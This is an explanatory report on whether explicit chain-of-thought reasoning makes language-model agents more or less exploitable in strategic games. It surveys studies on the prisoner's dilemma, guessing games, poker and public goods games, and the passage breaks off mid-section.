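# Does Explicit Reasoning Make Language Model Agents More or Less Exploitable in Strategic Interaction?

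## What does it mean for a reasoning agent to be exploitable?

A language model agent is a program that chooses its actions using a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text to produce text. People now give these agents some tasks that involve another party with different interests, such as a seller who wants a higher price or a rival setting prices in the same market. Researchers have therefore begun to test how the agents behave toward a counterpart, meaning the other player, negotiator or agent.

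Recent models can write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. This sometimes makes an agent harder to take advantage of, but it could also make the agent more predictable, or lead it to betray a partner it would have done better to keep. Telling these cases apart requires a definition of "exploitable". Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others do, gives an exact definition for only some kinds of interaction.

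### How a language model agent acts

A language model only produces text, so a program connects it to the game. The program gives the model a prompt describing the situation and the available actions. The model generates a reply one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, sampling each from a probability distribution over its vocabulary, and the program reads the action from the reply. In a repeated game, the program also reports the results of earlier rounds, and in a negotiation, the actions are messages and offers. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, used about the simplest version possible. The prompt listed both players' earnings for every combination of choices and gave the actions neutral names such as J and F. In one condition, the model had to reply with a single letter. In the other, it had to think step by step and end with a sentence naming its choice.

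Each new token depends on all the text before it, including what the model has just written. A chain of thought can therefore change an action, because the final letter depends on several hundred words of analysis as well as the prompt. The counterpart does not normally see this analysis.

There are two ways to get a model to produce intermediate reasoning steps, and the older is to ask for them in the prompt. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave the model a few worked examples with the steps written out. With eight such examples, Google's PaLM model reached the highest accuracy recorded at the time on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. Simply telling a model to think step by step can have a similar effect.

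The newer way to get explicit reasoning is to train for it. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes doing this with an experimental model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, using reinforcement learning, which makes a behaviour more likely when it earns a reward. For each question in mathematics, coding or logic, the model wrote 16 answers. An automatic check scored each one on whether the final answer was right and whether the reply kept to the required format, but not on the reasoning. Training then raised the probability of the answers that scored above the group's average. During training, the replies grew longer, the model began to check and revise its own steps, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. A model trained this way is called a reasoning model.

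The difference between the two methods matters a great deal for strategic behaviour. Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights (the numbers that training sets), which prompting does not, so it may change how the model acts even when it answers without reasoning first. The questions in DeepSeek's reasoning training also had checkable answers and involved no counterpart. Nothing in that stage rewarded a good bargain or a well-judged refusal, so any skill at these has to carry over from mathematics and code or come from some other part of the training. The released model, DeepSeek-R1, went through further stages that rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness, and these may well have affected how it treats a counterpart too.

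### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theory describes an interaction by its players, the actions each can take, and numerical payoffs that measure how good each outcome is for each player. Its best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who in 1950 persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row.

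de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, presented it to language models as an investment game. Two players each choose project green or project blue. If both choose green they get 5 points each, and if both choose blue they get 3 each. If they choose differently, the one who chose blue gets 7 and the other gets 2. Green is cooperation and blue is defection; the colours are there so that neither option sounds like the virtuous one. In the table the agent's payoff comes first.

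| | Counterpart cooperates | Counterpart defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 5, 5 | 2, 7 |
| Agent defects | 7, 2 | 3, 3 |

A best response is the action that gives a player the highest expected payoff, given what the others do. In this game, the agent's best response is to defect whether the counterpart cooperates (7 points rather than 5) or defects (3 rather than 2). An action that does better than every alternative whatever the others do is a dominant strategy, and defection is dominant for both players. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which everyone is playing a best response to everyone else, so nobody gains by changing alone. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium here. Yet both players would be better off if they both cooperated, since each would get 5 points rather than 3. A social dilemma is a game like this one, in which each player gains by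 defecting but all do better if all cooperate.

Players can also randomise, which game theorists call playing a mixed strategy. Suppose the agent cooperates with probability *p* and the counterpart with probability *q*. Weighting the four outcomes by their probabilities gives the agent an expected payoff of

3 + 4*q* − *p*(1 + *q*).

The term containing *p* is never positive, so cooperating always lowers the agent's payoff, by 1 point against a sure defector and by 2 against a sure cooperator. The counterpart's choice matters more, since its cooperation adds 3 or 4 points, but the agent cannot influence that choice in a single round. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cooperation among language models, includes a reply in which Google's Gemini 3 Flash works through the same algebra for slightly different payoffs and then assigns 100% probability to defection.

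These payoffs are only numbers in a prompt. Foster paid the models nothing and did not tell them to maximise their earnings, whereas Tewolde and colleagues told each model to maximise its own points. An agent given that instruction fails at its task if it cooperates in a one-shot dilemma. Without the instruction, an agent that cooperates may be pursuing another goal, such as a good result for both players. An agent can therefore be called exploited only relative to some goal, and for an agent at work that is usually the goal of the person or company it acts for.

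### When one side's gain is the other's loss

In a two-player zero-sum game the payoffs always add up to zero, and here exploitability has a precise meaning. Every such game with finitely many actions has a single value *v*, the payoff the first player can expect when both play equilibrium strategies. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) gives the standard definition: a strategy's exploitability is how far its worst-case payoff falls short of the game's value. For the first player's strategy *x* this is

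exploitability(*x*) = *v* − min over *y* of *u*(*x*, *y*),

where *u*(*x*, *y*) is the player's expected payoff when the counterpart answers with *y*. The worst case is also the counterpart's best response, because in a zero-sum game a counterpart helps itself exactly as much as it hurts the player.

One version of Foster's game, matching pennies, illustrates this. Row chooses Top or Bottom while Column chooses Left or Right. Row gets $20 when the choices match (Top with Left, or Bottom with Right) and $10 when they do not, and Column gets the reverse. The payoffs always add up to $30, which makes the game strategically equivalent to a zero-sum game. In equilibrium each side randomises evenly and expects $15. If Row instead plays Top 70% of the time, a Column player who knows this always plays Right, and Row's average falls to $13, so Row's strategy has an exploitability of $2. If Row always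 plays Top, Column can hold Row to $10, and the exploitability is $5.

An equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero, so the player gets at least the value of the game even if a counterpart knows the strategy. *StratFormer* (2026), a study of how poker-playing programs adapt to their opponents, explains that equilibrium play may win less than it could against a weak opponent. A best response to that opponent wins more, but can become highly exploitable if the player has misjudged who it is facing. A Row player who becomes convinced that Column favours Left should play Top every time, and is then as exploitable as anyone can be in this game.

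Low exploitability also differs from skill. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) compares a chess program that always resigns with a strong one that a single clever line of play can beat. Both lose in the worst case, so they are equally exploitable, even though the second is clearly the better player.

A researcher has to estimate a language model's strategy from a sample of its choices. Foster gave each model the same prompt many times, split the replies at random into two halves, used one half to pick the opponent's most profitable action, and scored that action against the other half. Scoring it on the first half would have counted chance patterns as weaknesses. For six models that wrote out their reasoning and had no random-number tool, the opponent's gain ranged from 16% of its equilibrium payoff against Gemini 3.8 Flash to 56% against Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. These figures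 cover only agents that reason, so they don't show whether agents that answer at once are more or less exploitable.

Foster's opponent also has between 5 and 20 earlier replies to the identical prompt, with the same letters and the same order of options. A stranger who meets an agent only once has no such record, though language model agents are easier to study in advance than people are. Many users may delegate to copies of the same model, and Foster observes that experience against one copy could help an opponent against the others.

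### When both sides can gain

Negotiations and social dilemmas are general-sum games, in which the total payoff is not fixed and both sides can gain. The zero-sum definition of exploitability does not work for these games.

There may be no single value from which to measure exploitability. Suppose two firms must choose the same delivery day but disagree on which day is best. Each day is an equilibrium, and each gives the firms different payoffs. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* notes that in a zero-sum game, two players can take their strategies from different equilibria and the result is still an equilibrium. If the two firms did that, they would choose different days. With more than two players, according to *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, theorists have not even agreed on what should count as a solution.

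The counterpart's gain also no longer equals the agent's loss. In another of Foster's versions of matching pennies, Row gets $40 instead of $20 for matching on Top, and everything else is unchanged. In equilibrium, Row now expects $17.50 and Column $15. If Row always plays Top and Column answers with Right, Column gets $20, which is $5 more than in equilibrium, and Row gets $10, which is $7.50 less. Either the $5 gain or the $7.50 loss could reasonably be called the exploitability of Row's strategy.

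Researchers change the measure to suit the game. *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games* (2020) reports exploitability for zero-sum games but, for general-sum games, reports what a strategy earns against a best-responding opponent. For the seven-player board game Diplomacy, *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) describes two ways of estimating how far others could exploit a program. Its developers trained a second program to beat it, and had expert humans play repeatedly against six copies of it. Such estimates are lower bounds on exploitability, since a better exploiter may exist. They can also make an agent look more skilled than it is. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) warns that agents could score well by playing pre-arranged moves and uniting against anyone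 who deviates, without being good at the game.

Tewolde and colleagues say more bluntly that there is no independent measure of performance in general-sum games, only performance relative to a population of other agents. They test each model against different models (cross-play) and against a copy of itself (self-play). A model's average performance therefore depends on which other models took part, and a high average may partly reflect opponents that were easy to exploit.

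It is therefore better to distinguish between the agent's own payoff, the joint payoff of all players, and how much a counterpart who knows the agent's behaviour can gain at its expense. For general-sum games, this report uses "exploitability" to mean the third quantity, which always needs a stated benchmark. The prisoner's dilemma shows how differently the three can change.

| Agent | Counterpart | Agent's payoff | Counterpart's payoff | Joint payoff |
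|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Always cooperates | Defects (best response) | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| Always defects | Defects (best response) | 3 | 3 | 6 |

If an agent cooperates unconditionally, a counterpart who knows this defects and raises its own payoff from the 5 of mutual cooperation to 7. The agent gets 2, when defecting would have secured 3. Compared with mutual cooperation, the counterpart gains 2 points and the agent loses 3. Compared with the equilibrium of mutual defection, the counterpart gains 4 and the agent loses only 1. Both comparisons are correct, but a study that reports only one can make the same behaviour look like a serious weakness or a small risk.

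An agent that always defects cannot be exploited in this way, because its counterpart can do no better than defect too, which leaves both with 3. But the agent also forgoes the 5 it could have received with a counterpart willing to cooperate, and two such agents receive 6 in total when they could have received 10. In a single round against a purely self-interested counterpart, the agent loses nothing by defecting, because that counterpart would have defected anyway. It does lose when the players meet again, or when the counterpart would have returned cooperation for some other reason. A fall in exploitability is therefore weak evidence of better play unless one also knows how the agent's own payoff changed.

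*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) calls an agent robust against exploitation if it stops cooperating when it has evidence that the other player is uncooperative. That evidence comes from earlier behaviour, so an agent can hardly do this in a game with a single simultaneous choice. Repeated play also lets the other player use new strategies, such as extortion, which keeps the extortioner's gain over the mutual-defection payoff at a fixed multiple of the other player's gain.

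The same three quantities apply to bargaining. Suppose an agent would sell an item for as little as $60 and the buyer would pay up to $100. These are their reservation prices, the worst prices each would accept. The difference of $40 is the surplus, the total gain from a deal, which the price divides between them. At $80, each side gains $20. A buyer who learns that the agent always gives in eventually can offer $61 and wait, taking $39 of the $40 surplus without reducing the total. An agent that refuses any price below $95 is hard to exploit in this way, but it will lose some sales, and neither side gains anything when that happens.

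### Four ways to test the effect of reasoning

The simplest test changes only the prompt. In Tewolde and colleagues' benchmark, which uses typical wording, one instruction tells the model to think step by step and explain its reasoning before it answers, and the other tells it to give only the answer. This comparison can show how asking for reasoning changes a particular model's choices.

Some models have a reasoning mode that an experimenter can switch on and off. Foster did this with three models run locally, and Tewolde and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Flash once with medium reasoning and once with none. Because the model stays the same, this comparison can show the effect of reasoning at the moment of decision, but not the effect of earlier training.

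Users can also set a reasoning budget for many models, either as a limit on the length of the reasoning text or as an effort level. Running the same model at several budgets can show whether an effect grows, levels off or reverses with more reasoning.

The remaining comparison is between older and newer models. De Melo and colleagues compared Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, which they class as non-reasoning models, with the reasoning models Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2. This can show how behaviour has changed between generations of widely used models, but not how much of the change is due to reasoning, because the generations also differ in training data, scale and safety tuning. They acknowledge this and say it would help to test a single fixed model with its reasoning switched on and off, ideally over a range of reasoning budgets.

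## Does reasoning bring an agent closer to the best move?

The best move usually depends on what the counterpart will do, so an agent can go wrong by predicting the counterpart badly or by responding badly to a good prediction. These two errors are much easier to tell apart in a simple guessing game than in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where defection has the higher payoff whatever the other player does.

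### How many steps ahead to think

Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. A player who assumes the others choose at random expects an average of 50 and guesses 33. A player who assumes the others reason that way guesses 22, and the next step gives 15. Further steps approach 0, the game's Nash equilibrium.

Economists call this level-k reasoning. A level-0 player ignores what the others might do, and a player at any higher level *k* plays the best response to level *k* − 1. If level-0 players guess at random, a level-*k* player guesses 50 × (2/3)^*k*.

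People usually stop after a step or two of reasoning. *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev et al., 2025) compared language models with the people in earlier experiments. In one of those experiments (Nagel, 1995), the undergraduates' guesses averaged 36.73 and nobody chose 0.

Suppose the average of all guesses is 35, so that the winning number is 23.3.

| Reasoning | Guess | Distance from 23.3 |
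|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 33.3 | 10.0 |
| Level 2 | 22.2 | 1.1 |
| Level 3 | 14.8 | 8.5 |
| Equilibrium | 0 | 23.3 |

The player who reasons all the way to 0 loses to anyone who guesses between 1 and 46. That player calculates correctly but wrongly assumes that everyone else will reason just as far. Deeper reasoning helps here only if the player also correctly predicts what the others will do.

The two-player version is an exception because the lower guess always wins, so a player who chooses 0 cannot lose and doesn't need to predict the other player's guess. Even so, Alekseenko and colleagues report that only 10% of undergraduates and 37% of the audience at economics and psychology conferences chose 0 in an earlier experiment.

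### Reasoning models think further ahead

In *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Kader and Lee (2024) asked three reasoning models and three standard ones for 100 guesses each in an 11-player game. They fitted a variant of the level-k model in which each player expects the others to be a mixture of all the lower levels. Its fitted parameter, τ (tau), is the average number of reasoning steps.

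| Company | Standard model | τ | Reasoning model | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 2.39 | o1 | 4.42 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.87 | Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking | 4.00 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 | 0.86 | Gemini Flash Thinking 2.0 | 2.46 |

In the two-player version, where depth is always an advantage, o1's estimate rose to 7.09 and its play was almost perfectly rational.

Some of this depth may come from familiarity with the game. Kader and Lee changed the multiplier from two thirds to four thirds, so the same reasoning led up to an equilibrium of 100. Estimated depth fell to 0.95 for o1 and to zero for the other five models. Kader and Lee suggest that the models had mostly seen the two-thirds version in training. In another game, where players request a sum of money and earn a bonus for asking for exactly one unit less than the other player, people reasoned further ahead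 than every model except Gemini Flash Thinking.

### Do models overestimate their opponents?

A model that thinks four steps ahead will guess too low against people who think one or two steps ahead. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* reports that models do this, playing "too smart" and losing. The article describes the published version of Alekseenko and colleagues' study. The earlier version gives average guesses for several groups of opponents, and two thirds of each human average is roughly the number that would have won.

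| Opponents | Human average | Winning number | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates (1995) | 36.7 | 24.5 | 21.2 | 17.8 | 9.8 |
| Economics undergraduates | 29.3 | 19.5 | 23.7 | 22.8 | 13.5 |
| Game theory conference audience | 19.0 | 12.7 | 5.9 | 7.4 | 2.7 |

All three models guessed too low against the first and third groups, but GPT-4o and Claude guessed too high against the economics students, so the evidence for a general overestimate is weaker than the headline suggests. The prompt also told each model that it had the same skills and intelligence as its opponents, which may have led it to imitate them instead of trying to beat them. These 2024 models were not reasoning models. The published version covers some newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, according to The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality,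 study finds*.

Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, gave 28 models the same game, with the reasoning models set to their maximum budget. Twenty-one of the models guessed lower when the prompt described their opponents as AI models instead of humans. Their median guess was 20 against humans and 0 against AIs. The guess of 20 looks like a sensible forecast of human play, since it is exactly right if people average 30. The guess of 0 is more doubtful, because the other seven models' median guesses against AIs ranged from 0 to 50, so the winning number among all 28 would be above 0. Older models can also guess far above 0. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) reports that ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2 both guessed 50 in a three-player version.

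Kim interprets the difference between the two guesses as self-awareness, but it may only reflect what the models had learned about how people and AIs play. The difference also isn't specific to reasoning models, since GPT-4.1, a non-reasoning model, behaved the same way.

The clearest evidence of overestimation comes from Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*. They designed four games in which each level of reasoning leads to a different action, and tested four models, with reasoning switched on where available. In one condition, they described how many steps ahead the opponent was thinking. In the other, the model had to infer this from 30 of the opponent's past actions. The table shows the range across the four models in how often they chose exactly the right action. The figures for past play come from the opponents who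 played most consistently.

| Game | Opponent's level described | Only past play shown |
|---|---|---|
| Modified money request | 49–91% | 80.5–90.5% |
| Five-player ring | 41–87% | 55–66% |
| All-pay auction | 54–92.5% | 10–18% |
| Nash demand (claiming shares of a fixed total) | 49–88% | 0.5–2.5% |

Even against the simplest opponent, who did not think strategically at all, the models that saw only past play made choices several steps beyond the best move. In their chains of thought, they often identified this opponent's action correctly, but their choices did not follow from it.

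The modified money request game shows how much such an error can reduce a player's payoff. Each player asks for between 50 and 70 points and receives that amount, plus 24 points for asking for exactly 2 fewer than the opponent. Against an opponent who always asks for 70, the best request is 68, which earns 92. A player who reasons three steps further asks for 62 and earns only 62.

Reasoning about the opponent seemed to help. DeepSeek v4 Pro chose correctly in 21.4% of the trials in which its chain of thought mentioned that the opponent was reasoning about its own choice, and in 10.4% of the other trials. All four models showed the same pattern. The explicit reasoning may have caused the difference, or the models may simply have reasoned this way more often in easier trials.

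### Does asking for reasoning help the same model?

Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, tested 22 models on 13 one-shot games, then retested 13 of the models on the same games with a chain-of-thought prompt. The games included zero-sum contests, prisoner's dilemmas, coordination games, and games in which players had to infer hidden information.

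Their behavioural model, truncated quantal response equilibrium, combines levels of reasoning with random mistakes. A player at level *k* chooses each action *a* with a probability proportional to

exp(γ · *k* · *U*(*a*)),

where *U*(*a*) is the payoff the player expects from that action against lower-level players. A level-0 player therefore chooses at random, and players at higher levels pick the better action more reliably. The levels follow a Poisson distribution with mean τ, so τ again measures average depth of reasoning. The other parameter, γ (gamma), allows for differences between games in how strongly payoffs affect choices. Jia and colleagues estimated both from 30 replies per game.

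Without the extra prompt, the reasoning models o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 had the highest τ in most games, but τ varied widely from game to game. o1's τ was 4.74 in the basic zero-sum game and 0.14 in the basic prisoner's dilemma, while DeepSeek-R1's was 0.08 and 2.72 in the same two games.

The chain-of-thought prompt brought no consistent improvement, and the same model could gain a lot in one game and lose as much in another.

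| Model | Game | τ without prompt | τ with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | Basic zero-sum | 1.13 | 4.26 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Basic cooperation | 3.39 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Basic cooperation | 0.18 | 3.27 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Signalling | 3.41 | 0.08 |

In the 166 such comparisons that their full results allow, τ rose in 81 and fell in 85. Jia and colleagues observe that the gains cluster where τ started below about 1.8. It rose in 72 of the 133 cases that started below 1.8, but in only 9 of the 33 that started above it. They suggest that weaker models benefit from the structure, while stronger ones may already do this reasoning internally.

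Noise could also account for much of the pattern, given 30 replies per game and swings this large. If the estimates are noisy, an unusually low one will tend to rise when researchers repeat the measurement, and an unusually high one will tend to fall, even if the prompt has no effect.

A higher τ also does not necessarily mean a higher payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, it mostly means a model defects more consistently.

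### What can go wrong with the scores

Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, re-examined their own benchmark of 1,855 games and withdrew several of its main findings. They had limited every reply to 1,024 tokens, and some reasoning models used them all on hidden reasoning and returned nothing. The software then filled in a fixed move without reporting an error.

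In a bluffing game, 1,274 of the 1,280 moves recorded for the reasoning model Kimi K2 were replacements that the software made when the model gave no answer. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the software recorded an empty reply as defection, which made cooperation appear to decline over time when it had stayed at around 90%. In an auction, the replacement happened to be the equilibrium bid, so a model that had not answered appeared to play perfectly. The models that did answer also received inflated ratings for beating opponents that had not.

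This error makes it especially hard to tell whether reasoning helps, because reasoning models are the most likely to reach the limit on reply length before they give an answer. Reasoning can then look cooperative, hostile or very skilled, depending on how the software handles an empty answer.

The audit also found problems that a higher limit would not fix. Pechon-Elkins and Chun had compared the models' bluffing with an equilibrium rate of 0.34, which came from a game with different payoffs. In the game they used, the equilibrium rate is two thirds when a player's hidden number is 3 or less. GPT-4o-mini's bluffing also depended on how the game was described. It bluffed 8% of the time under the original description and 65–67% under two plainer descriptions of the same payoffs, while Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed near 59% under all three.

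They also fitted λ (lambda), which measures how sharply a model's choices respond to payoffs and corresponds to γ*k* in Jia and colleagues' formula. λ can change even when a model's rationality doesn't. Doubling every payoff would halve the fitted λ if the model behaved exactly as before, and λ also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. Assuming that each language model bluffs at its own fixed rate predicted new choices at least as well as every equilibrium or quantal response model they tried. A language model can therefore have a fairly high λ without calculating anything about its opponent.

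Jia and colleagues use γ to separate depth from the effects of a particular game, so these criticisms apply less directly to τ. But τ is also a summary of choices under one set of assumptions and one wording of the prompt. Such scores can reasonably be used to describe how a model behaved in a given test, but it is much riskier to treat them as measures of a general strategic ability that would protect an agent elsewhere.

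### Measuring exploitability directly

In a zero-sum game, researchers can calculate how much a best-responding opponent would win, with no need to fit a behavioural model. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, did this with randomly generated payoff tables that no model could have memorised. They asked Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, for both players' equilibrium strategies. They then added up what each player could gain by switching to a best response, and divided the sum by twice the range of payoffs. An answer counted as a success if the result was below 0.10, and the model had four attempts.

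The model succeeded on 34% of games with two actions per player, 18% with three and 2% with five. The simple rule of always choosing the action with the best worst-case outcome succeeded on 72%, 74% and 28%. Yet the model had perfect accuracy on well-known games, so it had apparently learned their solutions without learning how to solve games. Showing it three solved examples reduced its success on two-action games to 10%. Training it on correct solutions to games with two and three actions raised its success on five-action games to 61%.

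Full poker is too large for such an exact calculation, but a loss to a strong program gives a lower bound on exploitability, since equilibrium play would break even on average when two players take turns in each seat. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) reports results against GTOWizard, a program that plays close to equilibrium. The figures give the loss per hand in thousandths of a big blind, the larger of the two forced bets.

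| Model | Default prompt | With expert guidance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (extra-high reasoning effort) | 132 | 57 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 170 | 87 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 204 | 80 |

The guidance cut the losses by about half or more. It came from a program that described the situation and retrieved advice written by expert players. Some of the original errors had little to do with strategy. In one hand, Opus 4.6 held a four and a seven with two more fours on the table, but it began its reasoning by stating that it held a king and a queen, and more reasoning from the wrong cards could not fix the decision.

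Reasoning that is rated higher may not win more either. In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026), eight models played two simpler forms of poker, and all lost to the equilibrium-based programs. In Leduc Hold'em, a game with a very small deck, an automated judge rated the reasoning of o4-mini, a reasoning model, highest overall. Yet over 100 games against each of four programs, o4-mini lost an average of 2.6 chips, while GPT-4.1-mini, whose reasoning was rated clearly lower, won an average of 14. A hundred games is a small sample, and in the other, larger game o4-mini did slightly better than GPT-4.1-mini.

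None of these results compares one model's exploitability with reasoning on and off. Foster's matching pennies experiment includes this comparison, but published poker tests that include it are hard to find.

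## Do reasoning agents cooperate less?

Better reasoning should lead a self-interested agent to defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Defecting protects it from defectors, but if the other player reasons the same way, both end up worse off than if they had both cooperated.

Most experiments on this question use the public goods game, a prisoner's dilemma for a group. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) puts each model in a group of four players with 100 points each. A player either keeps the points or contributes all of them to a pool, which the experimenters double and split equally among the four. Each contribution becomes 200 points, or 50 per player, so the contributor loses 50 points overall and each of the other three gains 50.

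| Contributors | Each contributor earns | Each non-contributor earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 200 | – | 800 |
| 3 | 150 | 250 | 700 |
| 2 | 100 | 200 | 600 |
| 1 | 50 | 150 | 500 |
| 0 | – | 100 | 400 |

A player always earns 50 points more by keeping the points, yet everyone earns 200 if all contribute and only 100 if nobody does.

### Adding reasoning to GPT-4o

The study takes its title from a 2012 paper by David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak, which found that people who decided faster in a public goods game were more likely to cooperate. They concluded that people may cooperate intuitively, and that reflection can lead them to act selfishly. Li and Shirado acknowledge that researchers still dispute this, and they cite Capraro and Cococcioni (2016), who report that extreme time pressure favours selfish choices.

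Li and Shirado tested whether language models behave similarly. Without reasoning, GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials. When they required it to write a set number of reasoning steps before choosing, cooperation was about 60% lower with five or six steps, and with 15 steps GPT-4o contributed in only 33% of trials.

In one five-step trial, GPT-4o clarified the objective, worked out the consequences of each choice, compared them, accounted for uncertainty, and then maximised its self-interest. The selfish goal came from the model's own reasoning. The prompt contained only the rules and a statement that everything else, including preferable strategies and future interaction, was uncertain.

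In another test, GPT-4o gave an answer and then had to reflect on it, consider the outcomes and answer again. This reduced cooperation by 57.7%. The result is harder to interpret, because asking for a second answer may suggest that something was wrong with the first. A comparison with a plain request to answer again would help separate the effect of reflection from the effect of being asked twice.

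### Five model families

Li and Shirado also compared reasoning and non-reasoning models from five companies, with 100 trials per game. In the dictator game, the model decides how many of its 100 points to give to a partner who has none. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player can give away 100 points, and the partner receives double that amount. Each cell below shows the result without reasoning, then the result with reasoning.

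| Models | Share given in dictator game | Cooperation in prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation in public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 50% → 42% | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47% → 30% | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 49% → 28% | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | 41% → 32% | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking off → on | 50% → 10% | 100% → 0% | 64% → 0% |

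Cooperation fell in every comparison, but by very different amounts. The Claude and Qwen rows are the most informative because each compares the same model with and without reasoning. In the prisoner's dilemma, Claude still cooperated almost every time with reasoning switched on, while Qwen went from always cooperating to never cooperating. The effect of reasoning depends heavily on the model.

DeepSeek-V3 almost always defected in the prisoner's dilemma even without reasoning, so not every non-reasoning model cooperates by default. But it gave away nearly half its points in the dictator game, so it wasn't simply selfish.

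In the dictator game, the partner makes no decision, so the reasoning models' lower giving can't come from better predictions of the partner's behaviour. It suggests that they put more weight on their own points. A purely selfish player would give nothing, though, and all of the reasoning models still gave something on average.

The other three games measured willingness to punish. In the ultimatum game, the partner proposes how to split 100 points and the model sets the lowest offer it will accept. If the offer is lower, both get nothing. In second-party punishment, the model has given points to a partner who gave nothing back, and can give up 6 points to take 30 away from that partner. In third-party punishment, it can do the same to a player who took points from someone else.

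| Models | Lowest acceptable offer | Second-party punishment | Third-party punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 10 → 7 | 13% → 4% | 98% → 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 9 → 8 | 100% → 74% | 100% → 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 10 → 22 | 90% → 79% | 95% → 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | 20 → 22 | 92% → 74% | 97% → 100% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking off → on | 28 → 21 | 96% → 57% | 100% → 59% |

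Second-party punishment fell in all five families, but on the other two measures DeepSeek and Claude moved in the opposite direction from the rest. These differences affect exploitability. Going by the averages, a proposer who knew the lowest acceptable offer could keep about 90 points against DeepSeek-V3 but only 78 against DeepSeek-R1. It could keep 93 against o1, slightly more than against GPT-4o.

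### Exploiting and being exploited

An agent that cooperates less may be protecting itself, or it may be taking advantage of others. To study this over time, Li and Shirado had groups of four GPT-4o and o1 agents play the public goods game for 10 rounds. They ran every mix, from all GPT-4o to all o1, 100 times. The agents learned the results of each round but did not know how many rounds there would be.

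Suppose, to simplify, that GPT-4o always contributes and o1 never does. In a group of four, a single o1 agent earns 250 points a round and its three partners earn 150 each. With two of each model, the o1 agents earn 200 each and their partners 100. The o1 agents still earn more than their partners, but no more than if all four had contributed. Each o1 agent earns 150 when there are three in the group and 100 when there are four.

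The real agents adapted to one another. GPT-4o contributed less over the rounds, especially in groups with more o1 agents. o1 contributed somewhat more alongside GPT-4o than with other o1 agents. In groups with two of each, cooperation started at 57.5% and settled below 50%. Within mixed groups, o1 generally earned more than GPT-4o, but groups with more o1 agents earned less in total.

After 10 rounds, the all-GPT-4o groups had earned an average of 3,932 points and the all-o1 groups 740. These totals seem to exclude the 100 points that each player received every round. Each contribution adds 100 points to the group's total, so a group whose four players all contributed in every round would gain the maximum of 4,000. The all-o1 groups therefore achieved less than a fifth of the possible gain.

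A contributor gives up 50 points it could have kept. At the contribution rates in the one-shot game, GPT-4o gives up 48 points a round on average and o1 only 10, so o1 is much less exploitable by this measure. But o1's high earnings in mixed groups come from its partners' contributions. That advantage shrinks as the partners stop contributing or are replaced by other o1 agents, and in an all-o1 group hardly anyone is exploited but everyone earns little.

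### Adding rewards and punishments

People often sustain cooperation by rewarding contributors and punishing free-riders. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave language models the same opportunity. Groups of seven agents played 15 rounds. Each round, every agent chose between an institution with sanctions (rewards and punishments) and one without. Each agent then received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute to its institution's pool, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among the members.

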